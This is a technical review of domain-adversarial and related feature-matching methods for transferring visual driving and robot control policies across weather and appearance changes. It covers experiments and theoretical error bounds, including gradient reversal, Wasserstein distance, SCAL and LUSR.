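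A linear classifier can miss information that a more complex one would find. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) used linear classifiers to predict lighting, viewpoint and sensor noise from a robot policy's features. The classifiers' accuracy was closer to chance after the policy was trained with the paper's method, but the paper notes that this doesn't establish that all the domain information is gone.

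### Finding drivable ground on real roads

*Addressing Appearance Change in Outdoor Robotics with Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner, 2017) applied the method to camera images from real drives around Oxford. Its networks interpreted images but did not control a car. In a preliminary task, a network had to recognise which of 20 places an image showed. It trained on 9,000 images from each domain, with labels only for the source images.

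| Source and target | No adaptation | With adaptation | Trained on labelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast to sunny | 68% | 82% | 88% |
| Day to night | 27% | 30% | 90% |

Alignment produced a large gain from overcast to sunny, but the gain at night was smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about five percentage points. A network trained on labelled night images recognised 90% of the places, so the images still contained the necessary information, but alignment didn't help the adapted network use it.

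Wulfmeier and colleagues then trained a network to mark the drivable ground in each image, which a motion planner could use. The source images came from midday and the target images from early evening, a much milder change than day to night. Adaptation raised mean average precision from 75% to 85%, compared with 94% for training on labelled evening images. When the domain classifier classified small patches instead of whole images, the score fell to 68%, below that of the unadapted network. Although weather and seasonal change motivated the work, they did not test this task across seasons or in rain.

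### Between Atari games

Two groups used the idea in reinforcement learning in 2018, both with Atari games. In *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018) tried to transfer what an agent had learned in one game to a different game. They stored 100,000 feature vectors from the trained agent and collected 100,000 frames of the new game from an agent that acted at random. They then trained a new encoder on these frames to produce features that a second network could not distinguish from the trained agent's, and that contained enough information for a decoder to rebuild the frame.

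The agent started with this encoder and then trained in the new game, using that game's rewards. In runs of 40 million steps, an agent that started from Breakout learned Pong about 800,000 samples sooner than one that started from random weights. Its score levelled off slightly lower, although it still won by 19 points.

Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018), in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, tested some changes closer to weather. Their agent had learned Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Without adaptation, it scored −15.9 when they added random noise to the screen and −20.9 when they inverted the colours. They kept the original encoder fixed and trained a second encoder for the altered game, so that a domain classifier could not distinguish its features from the original ones. The agent then trained further with rewards, and it reached a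 stable score at least a million frames sooner than the alternatives when the screen had inverted colours, an overlaid grid or a smaller picture.

The full method also inverted the colours of 30% of the frames during the original training, so its quick success on inverted Pong is weak evidence for adaptation. The version without this step still helped, but learned more slowly. Results were mixed between different games, and pairs with similar play, such as Pong and Breakout, showed no obvious advantage.

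### What changing the distance measure fixes

A domain classifier can be too accurate to help train the encoder. Suppose a feature lies between −1 and 1 in daylight and between 5 and 7 in glare. A perfect classifier always tells the two apart, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum, log 2. If the encoder changes so that the glare features lie between 2 and 4, the distance between the centers of the two ranges halves, but the classifier is still always right and the divergence is still log 2. The gradient of the divergence therefore gives no indication that the change was an improvement.

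The Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In this example it falls from 6 to 3, so the encoder has a useful gradient even when the distributions don't overlap. Roy and Konidaris (2020), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, used this distance to train policies. They replaced the domain classifier with a critic, a network c that gives each feature vector a score instead of a probability. The distance is

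W = max over c of  E_source[c(F(o))] − E_target[c(F(o))]

where c may not change faster than its input does. Without that limit, the critic could make the difference as large as it liked by multiplying all its scores. Roy and Konidaris enforced the limit roughly, by clipping the critic's weights to a small range. They also updated the critic five times for each update of the policy, because the distance is only accurate if the critic is close to its best.

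Their method, WAPPO, adds this distance to the loss of the standard algorithm PPO. It uses rewards from the source domain and a stored collection of target images that needn't be in sequence. They tested it on a pole-balancing task with changed colours and on 16 simple video games from the Procgen benchmark, which they modified so that only the appearance differed between domains. WAPPO scored higher in the target domain than all three alternatives on the easy versions of 14 games and the hard versions of 12. On the hard version of the maze game, it did worse than PPO without adaptation.

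One alternative redrew each target image in the style of the source domain before the policy received it. This worked better than WAPPO in the pole-balancing task, where the cart and pole fill most of the image, but not in the more complex games. The experiments show that WAPPO can align features well. But none of the alternatives used an ordinary domain classifier, so the experiments do not show how much of WAPPO's success came from using the Wasserstein distance instead.

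### Several backgrounds and no target images

In *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) used a domain classifier without any data from the target domain. They trained simulated robots against four different backgrounds, and the classifier predicted which of the four was in the image. They hoped that an encoder trained to make the four backgrounds indistinguishable to the classifier would also ignore a fifth. Because the method uses no target data, it is strictly generalisation rather than adaptation, and it suits a company that has recordings from several kinds of weather but none from the kind it is worried about.

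The method, DARL, outperformed SAC, the algorithm it builds on, in all four tasks with two unseen backgrounds. Li and colleagues then replaced the still backgrounds with moving videos. In a task where a two-legged robot runs, SAC lost up to 74.1% of its performance and DARL up to 23.5%. Each figure comes from the video whose features were furthest from that method's training features, so the two figures may come from different videos. One video showed a car driving, but only as a backdrop to the robot.

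DARL did less well in later tests. Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with seven other methods on eight Procgen games. Its average rank was 4.5, only slightly better than 4.9 for ordinary PPO. In a shooting game it scored 22 points to PPO's 30, although the results varied widely between the three runs. A method that selects image alterations automatically during training had an average rank of 3.1.

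Lee and colleagues' method, SAR, came first with 2.9 and needs no domain labels. It treats the mean and standard deviation of each feature map as the image's "style", a term for details such as background colour that don't matter to the task. An adversary replaces these two numbers with values chosen to change the policy's actions as much as possible, and the policy learns to keep its actions the same. Lee and colleagues name weather as an example of style in driving but did not test it.

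In the shooting game, SAR scored 28.9 with the adversary and 27.4 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adding simple colour changes to the training images raised the score to 33.7. SAR also did badly without distractions, scoring 325 in a walking task with a clean background, while the best alternative scored 930. It had the highest score in the same task under heavy distraction, but that score was only 112. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training images may have had too few styles for the policy to compete with the adversary.

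The experiments differ in what they changed and in what they required from the target domain:

| Work | Type of system | Difference between domains | Data from the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | Perception | Real weather and daylight | Unlabelled images |
| Carr and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Different Atari games | Images, then rewards |
| Hsu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Noise, colours and scale in Pong; different games | Images, then rewards |
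| Roy and Konidaris | Reinforcement learning | Colours and graphics | Images |
| Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Backgrounds | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Backgrounds, colours and camera angle | None |

The only experiments with real weather did not include a control task, and none of the reinforcement learning experiments involved rain, snow, darkness or a change in grip.

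### Unstable training and the weight λ

In ordinary training, a small enough step usually lowers the single loss. Adversarial training has two opposed objectives, so it may never settle, even with small steps. Suppose x is an encoder weight and y is a classifier weight. The encoder changes x to lower the product xy, and the classifier changes y to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both take a step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, which multiplies the squared distance from the balance point, x² + y², by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the pair spirals outward, doubling its distance from the balance point in about 140 steps.

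In reinforcement learning, the images in the source batch also depend on how the car drives, so they change as the policy improves, even if the encoder stays the same.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested many ways to stabilise training on the place-recognition task, and how they started training made a large difference. With an encoder pretrained on a large, general image collection, accuracy on sunny images was 72%. It rose to 82% when they also trained on the labelled task alone for 15 passes through the data before switching on the domain classifier. The same warm-up without the pretrained encoder gave only 53%.

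They also varied λ. With the objective that gradient reversal uses, the average accuracies over five runs were:

| λ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sunny images | 60% | 55% | 64% | 73% | 74% | 76% | 69% |

The three largest weights lowered the network's score, which was 68% without adaptation. Weights above 10⁻² risked reducing it to 5%, the score expected from guessing among 20 places. Ganin and Lempitsky, by contrast, raised the weight λ to 1 in all their experiments, so a value that works well in one system can't be assumed to suit another.

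Part of the trouble is that the reversed gradient is weakest when D can easily tell the domains apart. If D assigns a 99% probability that a target image comes from the target domain, the reversed gradient has a strength of 0.01, measured at D's output before the conversion to a probability. Wulfmeier and colleagues' alternative, the confusion loss, trains the encoder to make D give the wrong answer by lowering −log D(F(o)) for target images and −log(1 − D(F(o))) for source images. Its gradient in the same case has a strength of 0.99. This loss was easier to tune and gave the 82% result.

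Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion in reinforcement learning. They compared gradient reversal with a loss that pushes D towards equal probabilities for all the backgrounds. Reversal gave slightly higher rewards in unseen conditions and varied less between runs. It also took 23.4 seconds per training episode rather than 30.3, because the alternative has to update the classifier and the encoder separately.

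Another common precaution is to increase λ gradually, since an untrained classifier produces gradients that are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky used

λ(p) = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. Li and colleagues used the same schedule over the first million steps. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found it useful to limit the size of each gradient, which prevents sudden jumps when one network finds a weakness in the other. Adding noise to the domain classifier, a technique from image generation, made little difference.

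Nobody has a direct way to choose λ without target labels or rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their settings by accuracy on labelled sunny images, which an engineer who needs domain adaptation would not have. Their 82% may therefore be somewhat too high. This is less of a concern for the drivable-ground result, because they carried the main design choices over from the earlier task. An engineer could follow Ganin and Lempitsky and look for a λ that gives low source error and high domain classifier error. But in *BEACON*'s comparison, the method with the most closely matched features did not have the highest task success.

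Instability is still a problem. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (October 2026) calls the adversarial training of image generators notoriously unstable.

### Driving and robotics in 2025 and 2026

*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) applies gradient reversal to a driving policy in CARLA. It trains the policy with a classifier that predicts which town the car is in, then tests it on fixed routes in a town left out of training. It compares weak and strong reversal, and includes a version with the same network layout but none of the extra losses to separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the new layout. The domains are towns rather than weather conditions, but the same design could use a weather classifier.

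Reinforcement learning research in CARLA has often handled weather with methods other than adversarial feature learning, including training under varied conditions and meta-learning. Delavari and colleagues describe meta-learning as treating each weather or town as a separate task, so that the controller can learn a new one quickly.

In robotics, *AdvDex* (2026) uses gradient reversal in a large imitation learning model that learns to handle objects from human demonstrations. The domain classifier predicts whether the data came from a person wearing sensor gloves, a robot hand or a simple gripper. Reversal encourages the encoder to discard the hardware's appearance and keep the geometry of the task. As in driving, the model trains on its main objective at the same time, so the encoder can't match the domains by discarding everything.

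Complete invariance may be the wrong aim. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies trained on a mixture of simulated and real data. Policies with better-aligned features succeeded more often, but the domain could still be identified from the features. Lei and colleagues argue that both properties help, because alignment lets the policy transfer actions between domains and the remaining difference lets it adapt its actions to each one. Strengthening this combination raised success by about another 20%. A car that has to brake earlier on snow needs the same combination, since its encoder should find the lane in either season but still record that the road is white.

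## Whether matching features is enough

An encoder that defeats its domain classifier gives sunny and rainy images features with the same overall distribution. The case for expecting a policy to drive well on those features rests on five premises:

1. The best action depends only on what the two domains share.
2. A predictor's error in the target domain is at most its error in the source domain, plus a term for the distance between the two feature distributions, plus the error of the best single predictor for both domains.
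3. Adversarial training makes that distance small.
4. The error of the best joint predictor stays small while training changes the features.
5. A limit on the error of single predictions also limits the harm over a whole drive.

The second premise has been proved for yes-or-no predictions. The other premises are assumptions about the road, the encoder and the car, and each fails in some cases.

### Actions that depend on more than the scene

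Snow is a reason to slow down, so an encoder that hides it removes information the policy needs. Changes to the car cause a similar problem. In *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a driving policy in simulation and varied how the car responded to commands. When the response changed drastically, adjusting the policy's outputs was not enough, because the car needed a different plan.

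They addressed this by splitting the dynamics model in two. One part predicts how the car responds to a command, and the other predicts how the surroundings change as the car moves. An engineer could in principle match the features of the surroundings across all weathers and change only the car's part on a slippery road, but someone would still have to supply the grip value. The simple car model they used is also suitable only while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the grip. That limit is 3.4 m/s² on a dry road with μ = 0.7 but only 1.0 m/s² on snow with μ = 0.2.

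### A bound on the error in the target domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the second premise for predictors that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether the car should turn. For every predictor h in a chosen class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target domains, and λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the predictor in the class with the smallest combined error. Two predictors in the class may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the distance d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.

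The proof starts with a target image that h gets wrong. Either h* also gets it wrong, or h and h* disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a ½d of 5% and a λ of 1%, the target error is at most 8%.

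The distance d is useful for domain adaptation because it needs no labels. An engineer can estimate such a distance by training a domain classifier. If the classifier's error rate on equal numbers of source and target images is e, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the bound as the foundation of many feature-matching methods, including domain-adversarial networks.

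As a numerical guarantee the bound is of little use for a camera. An estimate from m images per domain adds a further term,

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m]

where v measures the complexity of the class of predictors and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With v = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 5%, this term is about 2, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 60 million images from each domain. The proof also assumes independent images, and successive frames of a video are nearly copies of each other. What the bound offers is a list of quantities that have to be small.

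### How small the distance becomes

*BEACON*'s robot policies, which were not trained adversarially, show that features can be brought closer together and still be far apart. In the block-stacking task, the maximum mean discrepancy between the domains' features was 0.168, about a third of the 0.534 under plain joint training. But a linear domain classifier had an error rate of only 13% on those features, which gives an estimate for ½d of 0.74. If the bound applied to these policies, it would allow the policy's error to rise by 74 percentage points. In the task with a mug, the classifier's error rate was 41%, which gives an estimate of 0.18.

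The estimate can also be too low, because the bound requires a classifier that can pick out every set of images on which two predictors disagree, and a linear classifier usually can't.

Adversarial matching can still help a great deal. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* took policies already trained by reinforcement learning and adapted only their encoders. The method combines a domain classifier with a second objective, which makes the features change from one step to the next as they did in the source domain. The average returns over nine simulated control tasks, where about 1,000 is the maximum, were:

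| Change in the target domain | No adaptation | Full method | Without the classifier | Without the second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 176 | 615 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 117 | 534 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 208 | 407 |

The domain classifier accounts for essentially all of the improvement. In a test where a real robot arm had to reach a red disc on a table, the success rate over 20 attempts rose from 15% to about 90%. The method therefore works on some control tasks, despite the problems with the general argument for matching features.

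### When matching raises the joint error

Ben-David and colleagues' bound assumes fixed features, so λ is a fixed property of the two domains. Adversarial training changes the features, so it can change λ. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which λ goes from the best possible value to one no better than guessing.

In their example each observation is a single number. Source observations lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" in the upper half of that range. Target observations lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" in the lower half. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors in either domain, so λ = 0. An encoder that adds 1 to every source observation and subtracts 1 from every target observation leaves both sets of features spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can separate them. But the feature 0.7 comes from −0.3 in the source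 domain, where the answer is "yes", and from 1.7 in the target domain, where it is "no". The same conflict occurs at every feature value, so at each value any rule is wrong in exactly one domain. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and λ = 1.

Driving data can produce a milder conflict without such a contrived encoder. Suppose the car should turn in half of the sunny images but only a tenth of the rainy ones, perhaps because the rainy recordings come from a motorway. If the features match perfectly, the policy must turn for the same share p of images in both domains. Its error rate is then at least the difference between p and 50% in the sun, and at least the difference between p and 10% in the rain.

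| Share of images for which the policy turns | Lowest possible error in sun | Lowest possible error in rain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The sum is at least 40 percentage points for every value of p. Rewards are available only in sunshine, so training favours the first row. The car then drives perfectly in sunshine but turns on straight roads in at least 40% of the rainy images.

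A policy that is right in both domains needs features that distinguish turns from straight road. A domain classifier with those features can label every turn "sunny" and every straight road "rainy" and be right 70% of the time. If an engineer strengthens the adversarial training until the classifier's accuracy falls to 60%, the policy's error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 20 percentage points. At 50% accuracy, which is normally the sign of success, they must add up to at least 40 points.

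Zhao and colleagues prove a general version:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the mixes of correct answers in the two domains, and d_Z is the distance between the feature distributions. Both are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled so that its maximum is 1, and the result applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Better matching makes d_Z smaller, which raises the minimum error. In the turning example with perfect matching, the formula gives a minimum of only about 7 percentage points, much less than the 40 from counting turns directly. The formula is still useful because it covers any method that matches features, including those with a separate encoder for each domain.

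They also trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairs of handwritten and photographed digit collections, with digit frequencies that differed within each pair. Accuracy in the target domain peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy in the source domain kept improving. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but an engineer needs target labels to find it.

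### Equal mixes and corrected mixes

One reply is to make the mixes equal. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* describes methods of this kind as "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ" (2020), and aims to match the features separately for each correct answer. In the turning example, an engineer could give each sunny turn a weight of 0.2 and each sunny straight a weight of 1.8. Turns would then make up a tenth of both datasets, and perfect matching would no longer force any errors. The engineer would need to know how common turns are in the rainy data. Unlabelled images don't show this directly, but a record of the steering wheel's position during the drive would give a good estimate.

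When the mix of correct answers is the same in both domains, matching features no longer forces an error, but the match can still be wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' number example, "yes" is the right answer half the time in both domains, so their formula gives a minimum error of zero, although the errors in the two domains actually add up to 100%. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out this gap and derives a different bound that does detect the failure. In driving, an encoder could match rainy left-hand bends with sunny right-hand bends, and vice versa. If both kinds of bend are equally common, the domain classifier can only guess, yet the policy steers the wrong way in every rainy bend.

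An encoder that already recognises bends before adaptation is unlikely to swap left and right ones, but the adversarial objective does not prevent it. Park and Lee (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, call matching single states "ill-posed" for this reason. They have the adversary compare whole sequences of states and actions instead. A swap is easier to detect in a sequence because, after a command to steer left, the matched features would change as if the car had steered right.

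The evidence on whether sequences are needed is mixed. In the table of returns above, the second objective, which serves a similar purpose, made almost no difference. Park and Lee studied a harder problem, in which the policy had learned from the simulator's exact state and then had to work from images. In all seven tasks, a method that compared sequences did better than one that stacked a few consecutive images. The need for sequences probably grows with the difference between the domains.

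### The policy chooses its own data

The sunny images depend on how the policy drives, so they change as it learns to stay near the lane centre. The rainy images come from a human driver or an older controller with its own way of driving. Even on the same road, the two datasets will rarely contain the same mix of situations.

In the lane-keeping model from earlier sections, the policy corrects a fifth of its measured offset at each step. Suppose the trained policy's offsets in the sun have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, while a human driver's offsets in the rain have a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The encoder can match the two distributions exactly by dividing every rainy offset by three. The policy then corrects only a fifteenth of the true offset in the rain. On the curve that pushes the car outwards by 0.05 m at each step, the car settles 0.75 m from the centre instead of 0.25 m, which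 leaves 0.1 m before it crosses the line. The extra 0.5 m comes entirely from matching the human's wider spread of offsets to the policy's narrower one, since the rain hid no information about the car's position.

*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* acknowledges that its method assumes a similar distribution of states in both domains. To meet this assumption, it collects both datasets with the same random policy. This worked surprisingly well on the simulated tasks and the robot arm, where random movements cover much of what the arm can do. A car that steered at random would leave its lane within seconds, so nobody could collect data in the rain this way on a public road. Random actions also fail to reach situations that require a skilled policy, such as taking a bend at full speed. The paper also reports that further adaptation did not always improve performance, which resembles the rise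 and decline in the digit experiments.

Collecting both datasets with the same competent controller on the same route would be more practical. But weather would still affect the data, because traffic slows down in rain and the controller may drift.

### From one prediction to a whole drive

Ben-David and colleagues measure the error rate as an average over independent images. In driving, an error changes the images that follow, as in the earlier example of growing errors, so a low error rate per image isn't enough to predict how the drive will end.

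Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound on the return itself. If the dynamics and starting states are the same in both domains, the gap in return is at most

Lρ(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ)

where T + 1 is the number of steps and ρ is the largest distance between the features of any state seen with and without the visual change. L measures how strongly a change in the features can affect the reward through the action. With γ = 0.99 and 800 steps, the gap is at most about 100Lρ.

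This ρ compares a rainy image with a sunny image of the same state, whereas a domain classifier compares only the two collections of images as a whole. In the swapped-bends example, the collections match perfectly but ρ is large. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues on simulated control tasks with changed colours and backgrounds were consistent with ρ being important, but they do not support matching overall distributions.

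Their proof also ignores the effect of a wrong action on where the car goes next, because it compares the rewards with and without the visual change at the same states. Adding that effect, with the kind of constants they use, makes the bound grow exponentially over time. In the lane model, the bound then allows a constant reading error of 0.3 m to push the car up to 0.3 × (1.2^t − 1) metres off course after t steps, which is 2.7 km after five seconds. The car actually settles 0.3 m off centre, because its steering keeps correcting part of the offset. The bound can't account for these corrections because it adds up the sizes of all the effects.

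The harm done by a given feature error therefore depends on whether the system tends to correct itself. Park and Lee's experiments show how widely that harm varies between tasks. They had 50 recorded runs from each target task, a sixth of the amount in earlier work. Their method, AIDA, adds imagined runs generated by a learned model of the dynamics, and ends each one when a classifier detects that it no longer resembles target data. In every task, AIDA recovered the true state more accurately than the two other adversarial methods. It kept 98% of the original policy's return for a robot arm reaching for a point, 81% for a running robot and 6% for a two-legged walker.

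Park and Lee attribute the walker's result to balance, since a small error can make it fall. The images were also part of the difficulty, because even a policy trained directly on them with unlimited practice earned only 20% of the original return. A car on a straight, dry road is more like the reaching arm, which can correct a small error later, but a car near the limit of grip in a bend may be closer to the walker.

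### Matching features state by state

Liu and Cao (2025), in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, address the mixed-up situations and the whole drive together. Their method, SCAL, aims to make the features of sunny and rainy images match within each state. A car 0.5 m left of centre at the start of a bend should produce the same distribution of features in both domains, however often that state occurs in each. In the turning example, turns can then have different features from straights, even though turns are five times as common in the sun.

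SCAL is an imitation learning method. An expert controller supplies the correct action in the source domain, and the loss J is the average difference between the policy's action and the expert's. Liu and Cao prove that if the features match in every state, the loss is the same in both domains. Drives in both domains start from the same distribution of states. A given state produces the same distribution of features in both domains, and therefore the same distribution of actions. Since the dynamics are the same, the next states also have the same distribution, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

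For imperfect matching they prove

J_T ≤ J_S + α√{[2γ/(1 − γ)](D + σ)}

where α is the largest possible loss. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two domains' features for the same state, a measure that is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. The term σ is the same divergence for the raw images, and training can't reduce it.

This bound is much weaker than the result for perfect matching. With γ = 0.99, it rules nothing out unless D + σ is below about 0.005, because the loss can't exceed α anyway. Sunny and rainy photographs of the same spot differ far more than that. Even with D = 0, when the losses are provably equal, the bound allows them to differ. The step-by-step argument and the experiments are better reasons to reduce D.

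To reduce D, SCAL gives the domain classifier the state as well as the features. The classifier can then use the fact that some states are more common in one dataset, so SCAL has to correct for this. In the turning example, a classifier that receives a turn with perfectly matched features should still give odds of 5 to 1 that it came from the sunny set. SCAL multiplies these odds by the ratio of the state's frequency in the rainy set to its frequency in the sunny set, here 1/5. This gives even odds, so the encoder receives no penalty. SCAL estimates the frequencies only once, before training, so they may become inaccurate as the policy improves and collects new source data.

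### What SCAL needs and what it achieved

The method needs a record of the state for every target image, but no rewards or expert actions from the target domain. In Liu and Cao's experiments, the state consists of the car's heading error, its distance from the centre line and the curvature of the track at three points ahead. On a real road, an instrumented car with precise positioning and a detailed map could supply these states in the rain, but this would cost much more than driving in the rain with just a camera.

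Someone with that information could also train a network directly to predict the state from a rainy image, though it isn't clear that this would work better. In Park and Lee's comparison, AIDA, which had no target states, earned a higher return than such a network in six of the seven tasks. Liu and Cao did not make this comparison for driving.

They tested SCAL on a simulated race track built with CARLA, keeping the track's shape but drastically changing its appearance. They trained 20 policies, each in a different source domain, until each imitated the expert almost perfectly there. They then estimated D for each policy and ran the policies in the target domain. A smaller D correlated strongly with a lower loss and a longer distance driven. This supports D as a predictor of performance when appearance changes.

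In a second experiment they adapted policies with between 128 and 2,048 target images, and trained five times for each dataset. Each dataset's images came from the whole track, mostly from near its start, or mostly from near its midpoint. They compared SCAL with DAgger, an imitation method in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. Here DAgger trained directly in the target domain. With all three kinds of data, SCAL's longest drives were about as long as DAgger's or longer, and SCAL remained stable with only 256 images, or 26 seconds of driving at ten images a second.

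SCAL also had unlimited practice in the source domain, so the comparison shows that it needs few target images but doesn't show whether it needs less training overall. In another demonstration, the target images came from a slow, cautious controller, but the adapted policy learned to race at high speed. Neither experiment included rain, darkness or a change in grip. Liu and Cao warn that suitable learning rates varied widely between their experiments and took considerable effort to find.

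### What would carry over to reinforcement learning

The result for perfect matching does not depend on the expert. If the features match in every state and the dynamics are the same, a policy trained by reinforcement learning also visits the same states and takes the same actions in both domains, so it earns the same return. Liu and Cao's description of the algorithm allows a reinforcement learning loss in place of the imitation loss, but they report no experiments with one. The simulator would supply the source states. Because a policy that learns by trial and error changes its driving so much during training, the program would have to keep re-estimating how common each state is. States that appear in only one dataset would remain unmatched, and a policy early in training visits many states that a careful driver in the rain would never record.

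The proof also assumes that each observation depends only on the current state, with independent randomness at each step. A raindrop that stays on the lens breaks this assumption. Suppose the sunny camera has independent errors of 0.3 m in each frame, while each rainy trip has a single error of the same typical size that lasts the whole trip. Across many recorded trips, the features in any given state could have the same distribution in both domains, but the car would wander by about 0.10 m in the sun and drive about 0.30 m off centre in the rain, as in the earlier calculation. Comparing sequences instead of single images could reveal the difference.

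The method does not account for loss of grip, because Liu and Cao assume that the dynamics are known and the same in both domains. Adding grip to the state variables would let the encoder represent a snowy bend differently from a dry one, but recordings from dry roads contain no low-grip states to match with the snowy ones, and the policy would not have been trained in such states.

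## Separating, translating and varying appearance before deployment

Adversarial matching can pair sunny left-hand bends with rainy right-hand ones. SCAL is designed to prevent this, but it needs a record of the car's state for every rainy image. Engineers have other ways to prepare a controller before it drives in bad weather. They can train an encoder to store the weather separately from the road, and give the policy only the road information. They can also redraw each camera image to look like the training weather, or train the policy in many weathers from the start.

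Separating and translating appearance both require images of the target weather. Training in many simulated weathers doesn't, but someone has to predict roughly what the target weather will look like and build it into the simulator.

### Splitting an image into road and weather

Xing and colleagues call their separation method Latent Unified State Representation, or LUSR. Its encoder compresses each image into two lists of numbers, a shared part z and a domain part w. The shared part is meant to hold what varies from image to image in any weather, such as the shape of the road. The domain part is meant to hold what all images from one kind of weather have in common, such as the colour of the sky. A decoder network rebuilds the image from z and w.

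The training program uses only a weather label for each image, with no labels for the road or the sky, and enforces the split through two training tasks.

The program takes two images from the same weather and swaps their domain parts, w, before the decoder rebuilds them. Each rebuilt image should still match its original, because the weather is the same in both. If w had stored the bend in the road, the decoder would draw one image with the other's bend and the reconstruction error would rise.

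The reverse process starts from a random shared part, z. The decoder combines z with two different domain parts, such as sunny and rainy, to produce two pictures. The encoder should recover the same z from both. If z stored brightness, the encoder would get different values from the two pictures.

Together the exercises minimise

L = −E[log p(o|z, w\*)] + KL + E‖z₁′ − z₂′‖₁

where w\* is the domain part from another image of the same weather, and z₁′ and z₂′ are the shared parts recovered in the reverse exercise. The KL term keeps the features close to a standard distribution. There is no adversary, so training avoids the instability of two networks with opposed objectives. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy in a single weather, with z as its only information from the camera.

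The loss does not guarantee the right split. An encoder could give sunny left-hand bends and rainy right-hand bends the same z and still perform both training tasks perfectly, as long as the decoder made the same swap. To check for this, Xing and colleagues drove a simulated car from the same starting point with the same actions in three weathers. The shared parts were similar across the weathers and the domain parts formed separate clusters, so such a swap probably didn't happen.

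What the encoder treats as weather also depends on the image collection. If every rainy image came from a motorway, the encoder could store "motorway" in the domain part, and the policy would never receive it. Raindrops on the lens are an effect of the weather, but their positions differ between images of the same weather, so the decoder can only rebuild them from the shared part, which goes to the policy.

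### The evening-to-rain test

For the CARLA test, Xing and colleagues trained policies in the late evening on one curvy route and tested them at clear noon and in hard rain. The average scores were:

| Method | Evening (training) | Clear noon | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 1,125 | 1,176 | 1,270 |
| DARLA | 842 | 194 | 188 |
| CURL | 1,112 | 44 | 74 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1,114 | 674 | 846 |
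| CycleGAN translation | 334 | 334 | 333 |

DARLA trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and encourages each feature to represent a single property. The policy still receives all the features, including those that represent the weather. Xing and colleagues suggest that DARLA also loses detail in complicated images because training the features to separate properties makes them less accurate.

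CURL trains an encoder to give two altered copies of one image similar features and to give different images different features. The encoder can easily tell a sunny image from a rainy one by the weather, so this training encourages it to keep weather information in its features. Xing and colleagues found that CURL's features clustered by weather.

The plain autoencoder's policy did not crash as quickly as CURL's, but it drove much more slowly in the new conditions. It averaged 744 steps at noon, close to the limit of 800, compared with 385 in the evening.

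Each score is an average over only ten episodes, and Xing and colleagues trained three models per method and tested the best one. LUSR's higher score in rain than in its training weather may therefore be luck, but the difference between 1,270 and 74 is much harder to explain by luck. All the methods compared here had access to images from the target weathers before the test, so the test measures adaptation. The rain left the road's grip unchanged, as it normally does in CARLA.

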